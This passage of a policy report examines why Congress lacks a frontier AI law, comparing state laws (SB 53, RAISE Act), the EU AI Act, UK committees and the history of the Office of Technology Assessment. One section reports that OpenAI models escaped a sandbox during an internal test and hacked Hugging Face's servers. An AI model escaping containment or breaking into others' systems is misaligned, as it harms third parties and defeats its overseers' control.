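| Congress has lost expertise | With no new specialists, committees obtain the Accord audits, find real flaws in them and get the companies to correct them |
| Incentives are missing | Democrats make no serious attempt to see the audits, or Republicans keep pressing Lutnick as hard from the minority |
| Delegation works without in-house experts | Commerce weakens its new chip rule or leaves it unenforced, and Congress learns of it from another newspaper story |
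| AI is too fast and closely held | Congress gets test results for unreleased models in time to influence their release, or passes a frontier law that still fits the newest models a year later |

Another year without a frontier AI law would be much weaker evidence, because a law is unlikely under all four views. Most bills will need Republican votes in the Senate, and Democrats will be far short of the votes to override a Trump veto. Subpoenas are better evidence because a Democratic committee can issue one without the president's signature. How its staff use the documents will show whether they understand them.

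## How state legislatures and other parliaments have handled AI

Congress's own rules and party rivalries could explain why it hasn't passed a frontier AI law, or something about AI could prevent any legislature from passing one. State legislatures and European parliaments have dealt with the same companies under different constitutions and with different staffs, and several have passed laws.

### What the states passed

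Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, Transformer reports. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1. That is about 8 percent of the bills, but the rate is rough because ten of the other states were still in session and trackers disagree about what counts as an AI bill. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, had already found more than 1,500 bills in 45 states by early April, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 1,208 bills and 144 laws for all of 2025, or 12 percent.

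Few of these laws deal with frontier models. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, drew the most legislation in 2026. States passed 14 laws on them, eight in states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers and six in states where Democrats did. Brennen found that states under full Republican control were almost as likely as those under full Democratic control to have passed an AI law by July (61 percent against 69 percent).

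By contrast, only California, New York and Illinois have passed general safety laws for frontier models, and Democrats control all three states. Connecticut, which Democrats also control, passed one of the provisions in those laws, protection for employees who report dangers.

### How California wrote SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Democrats had enough seats in the legislature to override Newsom, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. California's legislators, like members of Congress, evidently defer to an executive of their own party.

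Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for a framework. They reported in June 2025, and in July Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it and often help draft it. Much of the technical knowledge behind SB 53 therefore came from outside the legislature.

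Committee staff had a different job, telling members what they were voting on. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how frontier models work, sets out the evidence on their risks and goes through the bill clause by clause. It also lists 13 changes Wiener had made to satisfy opponents. He had dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The last amendments came less than a week before the hearing. A summary like this could have helped Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for a ban on state AI laws without knowing it.

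SB 53 relies on what the governor's experts called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. The law handles disclosure better than verification, because without the audits, the state mostly has to check a company's claims using what the company sends it.

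### New York's version

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir, so he could follow the technical arguments himself.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original too vague about large models. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. Under the original act, New York's attorney general could have read companies' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under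 the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports.

The New York column below follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amended law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Companies with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
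| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework |
| What they must tell the state in confidence | Summaries of risks from using models internally | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
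| Who receives the reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What legislators receive | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2028 |

New York improved on California in two ways that matter for oversight. Large developers must pay the costs of its new office, so the office doesn't compete with police and building repairs for money, as congressional analysts do. The office's yearly report also goes to the minority leaders and to the senior minority member of each technology committee. In Congress, by contrast, House Democrats in the minority could only ask for Nvidia's correspondence with the Commerce Department.

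Illinois required the yearly outside audits that California had dropped. The audits begin in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills but endorsed the Illinois bill. A few large states can set a standard for the whole country, and companies may prefer a single standard to many conflicting laws.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

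California's law faced an early test in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government can therefore say how often companies have had similar incidents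 without disclosing them.

The committee had told members in its analysis that Wiener was narrowing the definition, so lack of expertise is not a good explanation for this gap. Members passed the narrower bill because Newsom had vetoed a stronger one. The earlier wording might not have covered the hack. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, though he also argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

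New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so a similar hack would probably fall outside its law too. Copying lets a legislature use another state's expertise with little effort, but it also spreads that state's mistakes.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The legislature had about a week left to pass bills that year. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A governor can act in any month, an advantage over even a full-time legislature.

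Most of the enforcement has also come from executive officials. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deception and does not mention SB 53. OpenAI says that every major AI lab has the same problem and that Bonta has singled it out. Pennsylvania's attorney general, a Republican, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins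 Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Bonta went from investigation to lawsuit in about three months, so at least one part of state government can keep up with an AI incident. He did not have to wait for a new law because broad legal duties, such as the duty not to endanger the public, already applied to AI. But the public learned of the hack because the two companies disclosed it, and Bonta might have had nothing to investigate if they hadn't.

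### Staff, sessions and party control

In the mid-2010s, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted an average of about 1,250 staff in full-time state legislatures, about 470 in those between full-time and part-time, and about 160 in part-time ones. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, so their legislatures may have to wait more than a year to respond to a new AI model unless someone calls a special session.

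| State | How the legislature works | Party control in 2026 | Frontier AI safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Full-time | Democratic | Yes |
| New York | Full-time | Democratic | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Full-time | Divided | No |
| Michigan | Full-time | Divided | No |
| Illinois | Nearly full-time | Democratic | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Nearly full-time | Democratic | No |
| Connecticut | In between; about three months in even years | Democratic | Whistleblower protection only |
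| Texas | In between; 140 days every other year | Republican | No |

The National Conference of State Legislatures classes the legislatures of California, New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan as fully full-time. California and New York, which Democrats control, passed frontier AI laws, while Pennsylvania and Michigan, where control is divided, did not. Professional staff are therefore not enough to produce such a law. Neither is Democratic control, since Massachusetts and most other Democratic states have not passed one.

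A legislature may still need enough time and staff to pass a full frontier AI law. All three states with such laws have professional legislatures, while Connecticut, whose legislature has less time and fewer staff, adopted only one provision. But the three states are also large, and AI companies can't easily avoid doing business in them. Three laws are too few to separate the effects of size, staff and party.

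State politics may also become more partisan. Schiff notes in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but asks whether that will last. Chatbot laws still draw support from both parties, which suggests that Republicans object more to regulating how companies develop AI than to regulating AI in general.

### An experiment on what gets legislators' attention

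In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether state legislators respond when offered expertise. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office a story about AI's effects, expert information about AI, or, as a control, background on the think tank. Some emails stressed international competition, and others stressed ethics. The researchers then tracked who clicked links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

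The stories and the expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30 percent over the control, with no clear difference between them. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, conclude that stories seem to help legislators get up to speed quickly.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on legislatures and expertise. But the experiment measured interest, and a legislator who clicks on a link may not have understood the material or changed a vote. Few people click on links in unsolicited emails, so a 30 percent rise may mean only a few offices. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had little reason to think about AI. They would probably need less persuading to read about it now.

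In four other experiments, in two state legislatures, lobbyists gave randomly chosen members expert information about bills already under consideration. This had no clear effect on whether the members cosponsored the bills. They may have already made up their minds, or they may discount what lobbyists tell them. Either way, sending busy members information seems less useful than having someone they trust interpret it, as California's committee staff did with SB 53.

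### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament can't introduce them, but it amends and passes them with the Council, which represents national governments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without specific duties for general-purpose models |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its version by 499 votes to 28 |
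| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| March 2024 | The Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce those duties |

The EU's AI Act took more than four years from proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. METR estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, doubled every seven months during that period, which amounts to about 160-fold growth. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the text was already half negotiated, and general-purpose models did not fit a law that sorted AI systems by their intended use.

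The Council had proposed leaving the details of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI to the Commission, but the European Parliament wrote duties into the AI Act itself. Its negotiators kept binding rules in the final deal even though France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must normally also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

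The EU managed to regulate AI even though its lawmaking was slow and the technology changed while the bill was pending. It helped that the Parliament could still amend the bill. If the EU had finished the act in 2022, the Parliament would have had to wait for a new proposal.

The Parliament has weaker means of checking how the Commission applies the act. Two committees run a joint working group that questions officials from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Members can also send the Commission written questions, but the Parliament has no right to inspect a model. Nor did members have a vote on the code of practice, which tells companies how to comply with the act. In 2025 several members who had worked on the act complained that the draft code made important risk checks voluntary.

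The Commission can update the 10^25 threshold without a new law, but the Parliament or the Council can block the update, normally within three months. This power closely resembles the legislative veto that Congress lost in *Chadha*, and it suits a technical number that will probably need frequent updates.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has already had to amend its AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others.

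The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Commission had not proposed the ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026. Legislators moved quickly on a harm with visible victims, as Congress did with the Take It Down Act.

The Omnibus took about eight months, far less time than the original act, but critics can reasonably object that the EU moved quickly mainly to postpone its own rules. The delay also shows a limit of delegation, because Parliament had set a deadline that depended on standards bodies it did not control.

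### The United Kingdom's select committees

Because British governments seldom lose votes in the House of Commons, scrutiny falls largely to select committees, small cross-party groups of members who are not ministers. A committee chooses a subject, takes written evidence, questions ministers and companies in public, and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies within two months but does not have to accept any of the recommendations. Most committees have fewer than a dozen staff and hire outside advisers for technical subjects.

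British parliamentary committees can formally summon people and documents, but they have no practical way to punish someone who refuses, especially someone abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. The committee did obtain internal Facebook documents that year by ordering an American businessman who was visiting London to hand them over. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, outside the reach of a British summons. Congress can subpoena them there, although its subpoenas are slow to enforce.

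The UK House of Commons science and technology committee began studying AI governance in 2022. In August 2023 it asked the government to introduce a narrow AI bill that autumn, and the government declined. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee worried that some developers had not given the government's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release, and it wanted ministers to name those developers. Labour won the election that July and promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but more than a year later it had not introduced a bill.

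The committee identified a gap in the law that governments of both parties left open. Its chair since 2024, Chi Onwurah, is an engineer who used to work for the communications regulator, so the problem is not a complete lack of technical expertise in Parliament.

Parliament got more from ministers when they needed its votes. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons removed the amendments each time, but the final act required ministers to publish a report on AI and copyright, and an assessment of the economic effects, within nine months.

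#### Whether the AI Security Institute answers to Parliament

Britain has more expertise on frontier models in government than most countries. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, employs many technical specialists who test models, often before release. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Parliamentary committees can invite its officials to give evidence, and the National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, can examine how the institute spends money. But the institute's head answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament.

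Companies give the institute access voluntarily and might share less if they expected committees to publish the results, so ministers have a reason to keep some findings confidential. Parliament could ask for a confidential briefing, but it has no statutory right to the institute's test results.

### Whether better-staffed legislatures did more

Congress has several times as many staff as any state legislature, even without counting CRS, GAO and CBO, and much more power over AI companies. Yet California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not. The lack of a federal law therefore can't be explained by AI developing too fast for any legislature to keep up, or by Congress having too few staff overall.

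Political conditions explain more of the difference. In the three states, one party controlled the governorship and both chambers, and a simple majority could pass a bill, whereas a controversial bill in the US Senate usually needs 60 votes. Members of the European Parliament can amend the Commission's proposals without threatening a government led by their own party. In Britain, most members of the majority want the government to survive, much as congressional Republicans are loyal to President Trump. Newsom's veto and Hochul's amendments show that an executive can block or weaken a bill even under unified Democratic control.

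Expertise seems to have affected what the laws say more than whether they passed. The governor's experts gave Wiener a design that Newsom could accept, and the European Parliament needed people who understood general-purpose models to write duties for them. Legislators in these examples did not need a large in-house research staff, because they borrowed ideas from academics, advocacy groups and each other. The states may have relied more on these outside sources than on their own staff.

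In all these systems, checking how the laws work is harder, and the most sensitive information about frontier models goes to the executive first, if it reaches the government at all. Ziosi says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure the state hears about serious incidents. One contributor to that work has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

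California's legislature is due to receive its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents in January 2027. The summary will cover only incidents that meet SB 53's definition, so it could leave out the Hugging Face hack.

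## Bodies that give legislators technical advice

A legislature can set up its own office of specialists who work only for it, rather than borrowing outside expertise as the states did. Congress had such an office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for two decades, and members have tried several times to bring it back.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge technical programs on the word of people with a stake in them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects a technology was likely to have, and the office began work in 1974.

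The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history from 2020, explains who controlled the office. A typical study went like this:

1. A committee chair asked for it. The request formally came from the chair even when the committee's senior minority member wanted the study.
2. OTA's board decided whether to approve it. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party, and the two chambers took turns chairing it.
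3. OTA's staff did the research with contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then sent a draft to reviewers.
4. The committee received a report that set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one.

The board could also start studies itself, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, so neither party could do so alone if every member voted. The board also appointed the director, so the president had no say in who ran the office.

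OTA was small. From 1985 on, Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, though it also hired many contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million at the end. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 reports, or roughly 34 a year, counting background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings.

### The 1983 polygraph study

In February 1983, the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether science supported polygraph, or lie-detector, tests. A polygraph records physical reactions such as breathing and sweating, and an examiner infers from them whether someone is lying. Five weeks after the request, President Reagan authorized agencies to require employees to take the tests in leak investigations. In October, his administration said agencies could also use them to screen people with access to highly classified information.

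The Office of Technology Assessment published its answer in November, nine months after the request. It found ten studies of real criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86 percent of guilty people but wrongly judged 19 percent of innocent people to be lying. The rate of false accusations ranged from zero to 75 percent across the studies, so OTA declined to give a single accuracy figure. It found almost no research on screening, the use the administration wanted to expand.

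OTA also showed why most of the people who fail a polygraph screening would be innocent, even if the test were very accurate. Suppose one of an agency's 1,000 employees is leaking secrets, and the test is right 95 percent of the time. It will probably catch the leaker, but about 50 of the 999 innocent employees will fail too, so only about 2 percent of those who fail are guilty. If the test is right 99 percent of the time, about ten innocent people will still fail along with the leaker. A member of Congress could make this argument to an official at a hearing without knowing how a polygraph works.

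In September, before OTA finished its study, Congress had temporarily stopped the Pentagon from expanding its use of polygraphs, so the study arrived in time for the debate over what should come next. The House Committee on Government Operations devoted part of its report on polygraph policy to OTA's findings. The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, sponsored a bill that threatened most security screening outside the CIA and the National Security Agency. The intelligence agencies took the threat seriously, and their security committee collected 49 anecdotes about successful tests, which SECOM (1984) said should be of considerable value in the congressional inquiry.

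Brooks's bill did not become law, and Congress later let the Pentagon screen a limited number of people with polygraphs each year. In 1988 it banned most private employers from using them to screen job applicants. It is hard to measure how much credit OTA deserves, because many members disliked the policy before they had read the study. According to GAO's *Polygraph and Prepublication Review Policies of Federal Agencies*, in February 1984 Reagan also suspended a different part of his directive, which made officials submit their writings for review. OTA had not studied that part, so political opposition alone could evidently make the White House back down. The study probably mattered most because it gave a committee chairman who already wanted to act a better argument than the agencies had.

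### Why Congress closed the office

Critics said OTA was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and favored Democrats.

The complaint about speed was mostly fair. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that by the early 1990s a typical full assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders reply that its staff advised committees long before a report came out. According to the Brennan Center, for example, OTA staff used models during the Clean Air Act debates to show two committees what different provisions would do.

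The argument about duplication was weaker. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee that cut OTA's funding, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Later events suggest Inouye was right. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, after Congress had told it to run a pilot project, which it probably would not have needed if it had already been doing this work.

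The charge of bias centered on Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed in a 1984 paper that at least one part of OTA had put discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis, but it also found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist and a Democrat, later said OTA could see that the technology wouldn't work as its supporters claimed and had said so.

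Even neutral answers might not have satisfied Republicans, because Democrats asked most of the questions. Formal requests came from committee chairs, and Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's creation until 1995. Board members also benefited. Tudor and Warner report that about a quarter of OTA's studies went to committees chaired by someone on the board. Most other members of Congress got little from the office and had little reason to defend it.

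Saving money does not explain the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) very well. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which would have cut the cost to $15 million. Senate appropriators replied that the merger would harm CRS, and the final law shut OTA down. That law left in place the 1972 act that created OTA, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board.

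### GAO's technology team

GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team is the closest thing Congress has to a replacement for OTA. By 2023 the team was larger than OTA's permanent staff had been, and it planned to reach 165 people in 2024. But it also audits federal science programs and advises GAO's other auditors, so only some of its staff write for legislators about new technologies. Kosar told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing".

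Brown lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has completed or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles. Three of those deal with generative AI, and the other five with AI in medicine, cybersecurity and the prediction of natural hazards. None is specifically about dangerous abilities in frontier models. GAO works mainly on what Congress requests, so this gap probably reflects committees' priorities as much as GAO's.

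The team's full assessments can be nearly as slow as OTA's. In 2019 a Senate aide looking into facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO would need six to eight months just to staff the study. "So I'm doing my own research for now", the aide said. GAO has since added faster products. It writes two-page explainers, including one in September 2025 on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In it, GAO asks what agents could mean for jobs. The team also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO. An aide who has to brief a member that week would probably find a consultation more useful than a long report.

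GAO has one clear advantage over OTA for oversight because it also audits agencies. In April 2026, for example, it examined how agencies buy AI and urged them to collect and apply lessons from past purchases (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). An auditor on such a project can ask a colleague on the technology team whether a contractor's claims make sense.

Despite its size, the team's position is not secure. As of 2020, Congress had never given GAO explicit statutory authority for technology assessments and had relied on instructions in committee reports. In 2025, House members tried to cut GAO's budget nearly in half, according to the news site ArcaMax. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an advocacy page, reports GAO officials' warning that proposed cuts could end the technology assessments.

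GAO's independence is also in dispute. The president nominates its head but cannot fire him during his 15-year term. By law, congressional leaders of both parties first recommend candidates. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office (Heckman 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

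Ueland comes from the office that denies GAO has any authority over the administration. He might still defend GAO once he led it, but committees would have reason to question its audits of the president's AI policy. The Senate may not confirm him. If Republicans do not hold a vote before January 3, Democrats will decide whether to hold one. *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader, has promised a "bipartisan process" under a Democratic majority.

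### The German and British offices

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, set up its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) in 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract. Members from all the parties on the research committee choose its subjects together, so the opposition has more say than the minority in the US Congress had over requests to OTA.

TAB published a study of ChatGPT and similar models within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Transformer attributes this speed to Germany keeping its office when the United States closed OTA. That seems right, because the committee could turn to researchers who already knew how to write for it. But TAB was fast partly because it reviewed existing research instead of attempting a full assessment. It is unclear how much the study affected policy, since the European Union was by then writing the main rules on AI.

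In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with money from outside donors. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. Its board includes members of both houses and outside scientists. POST specializes in briefings of about four pages. Doctoral students on placements of a few months write many of them, and outside experts review them. This arrangement keeps costs low but leaves POST with few permanent specialists in any one subject. It published a general explainer on AI in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

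Short briefings suit members who need to understand a subject before a debate. They are less useful for checking a claim by a ministry or company, because checking may take weeks of work on a single question. Neither TAB nor POST has a right to examine a developer's unreleased models.

### Whether AI tools can supply the missing analysis

Congress could try to get more analysis from software. CRS has tested this on bill summaries, one of its simplest products. Over two years, it tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS director Karen Donfried described these results to the House Administration Committee on June 25, 2026.

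A success rate that low saves almost no time. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to write a summary. If she has to check every AI draft and start again whenever one fails, the tool saves time only if each check takes less than 3 percent of two hours, or about four minutes. At a success rate of 50 percent, she could spend almost an hour on each check and still save time. She could repair many of the failed drafts, so the real benefit may be larger than this suggests.

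The result is also weak evidence about the best current models. FedScoop does not name the six or give separate results for them, and models improved a great deal during the two-year test. CRS does not seem to have published results since June, but it plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year to hire five data scientists and AI developers and obtain a more specialized model that could handle confidential information.

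Members' offices have already gone further. Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, praised a tool that Representative Keith Self's office built for itself. It summarizes bills, suggests strategies for the House floor and drafts a statement of a regulation's likely effects, and each run costs less than a dollar. Steil did not say how accurate it is. An office may reasonably accept more errors than CRS, since its staff know the member's aims and can ignore bad advice, but they have less time to check the output. In the week of the hearing, an amendment summary from another office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

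Better models will probably solve much of the problem with bill summaries, because everything a summary needs is in the bill or in existing law. But judging a developer's safety claims can require test results that the company has withheld, and a model cannot recover those from the company's public statements. GAO (2026) requires staff to review any AI-generated material that informs its audits and to ground it in sources they can verify. The same rule would be sensible for committees.

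### Proposals to revive the office

In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Moran wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because of AI. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out. Tudor and Warner note that votes on such proposals have mostly followed party lines. R Street's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts about OTA's model, particularly among conservatives.

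OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less. That is a large sum compared with GAO's $860 million request for 2027, but not much more than the $83 million increase the Senate bill would give the Capitol Police.

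Other proposals would leave OTA closed:

- **An adviser's office.** In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments, recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office to help committees recruit technical staff. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to do so for so long. Congressional staff also told its researchers that they wanted a "standing roster of experts", according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.
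- **A hub inside GAO.** The Brennan Center would have GAO's technology team find outside experts for members and screen them for conflicts of interest. It suggests starting with subjects such as AI, on which the parties had not yet taken fixed positions when it wrote in 2023.
- **A Congressional Futures Office.** Tudor and Warner argue that Congress has plenty of information but too little ability to use it. Their office would work closely with members and staff and give them quick technical analysis of draft bills.

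The Futures Office comes closest to providing the fast technical advice that Congress lacks on frontier AI. When a member proposes a "kill switch" for powerful models, colleagues need to know within days whether it could work. At the rate METR measures, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold during one 18-month OTA assessment, and about threefold in the time TAB took to publish on ChatGPT. Long studies still make sense for questions that change slowly. OTA's 1983 arithmetic about false accusations, for example, is still valid and applies to any system that scans many innocent people or actions for a few bad ones.

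Bipartisan control is worth keeping, although it did not save OTA. The Brennan Center cites research in which even the most ideological congressional staff trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views. A board split evenly between the parties, rather than the president, should therefore choose the director. The senior minority member of each committee should also be able to request studies directly, as GAO already allows. That would give both parties a reason to defend the office, whichever held the majority.

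The polygraph study was useful because of its ties to a committee, which requested the study, held hearings and wrote legislation. But OTA had too few supporters because it served only chairmen, so a new office would also need to provide quick services for ordinary members. Funding for several years at a time would make these services easier to sustain. Congress could also charge large AI developers a fee set by law, as New York does, as long as the companies had no say in how the office spent it. A later Congress could still close the office under either arrangement, but it would have to do more than omit the office's funding from a spending bill.

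OTA had no guaranteed access to secret information. In 1983 the CIA said it had classified research that supported its use of the polygraph, and OTA published its report without reviewing that research. A revived office would face the same difficulty with AI companies' unpublished tests. The 1972 act requires only federal agencies to answer the office's requests, so its evenly divided board would have to vote for a subpoena to get documents from an unwilling company.

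## Reforms that gave Congress new powers and committees

The Office of Technology Assessment could show a committee what was wrong with a policy, but it couldn't change the policy itself. In August 1946, President Truman signed two laws, a day apart, that put experts closer to the people who made policy. The first created a committee on atomic energy with its own staff and unusual rights to information. The second gave professional staff to almost every other committee.

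### Professional staff for committees

The executive branch grew enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War, while congressional committees still had few experts of their own. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 let each standing committee except Appropriations hire up to four professional staff, chosen for fitness, not party. It also cut the number of standing committees from 33 to 15 in the Senate and from 48 to 19 in the House. Congress could therefore hire up to 128 professionals outside the two Appropriations committees. Some members lost chairmanships in the mergers, but the act also raised members' pay and gave them pensions.

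The act required committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies, which amounts to police-patrol oversight. It also limited committees' borrowing of agency staff and barred their own professional staff from taking executive-branch jobs for a year after leaving.

Committee staff grew from about 400 in 1947 to more than 3,000 in 1980. Bolton and Thrower's study of executive orders uses this period as its dividing line. The act's other aims did not last as well. Chairs controlled hiring, so many staff came to serve the chair's party, and in 1970 Congress passed another law to guarantee the minority party a share of the staff. The merged committees soon had more than 100 subcommittees. Lewallen and colleagues found that the average number of witnesses per hearing fell in sixteen of nineteen policy areas between 1971 and 2010. Science and technology was an exception, but its hearings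 averaged only eight witnesses, compared with eleven across all areas.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

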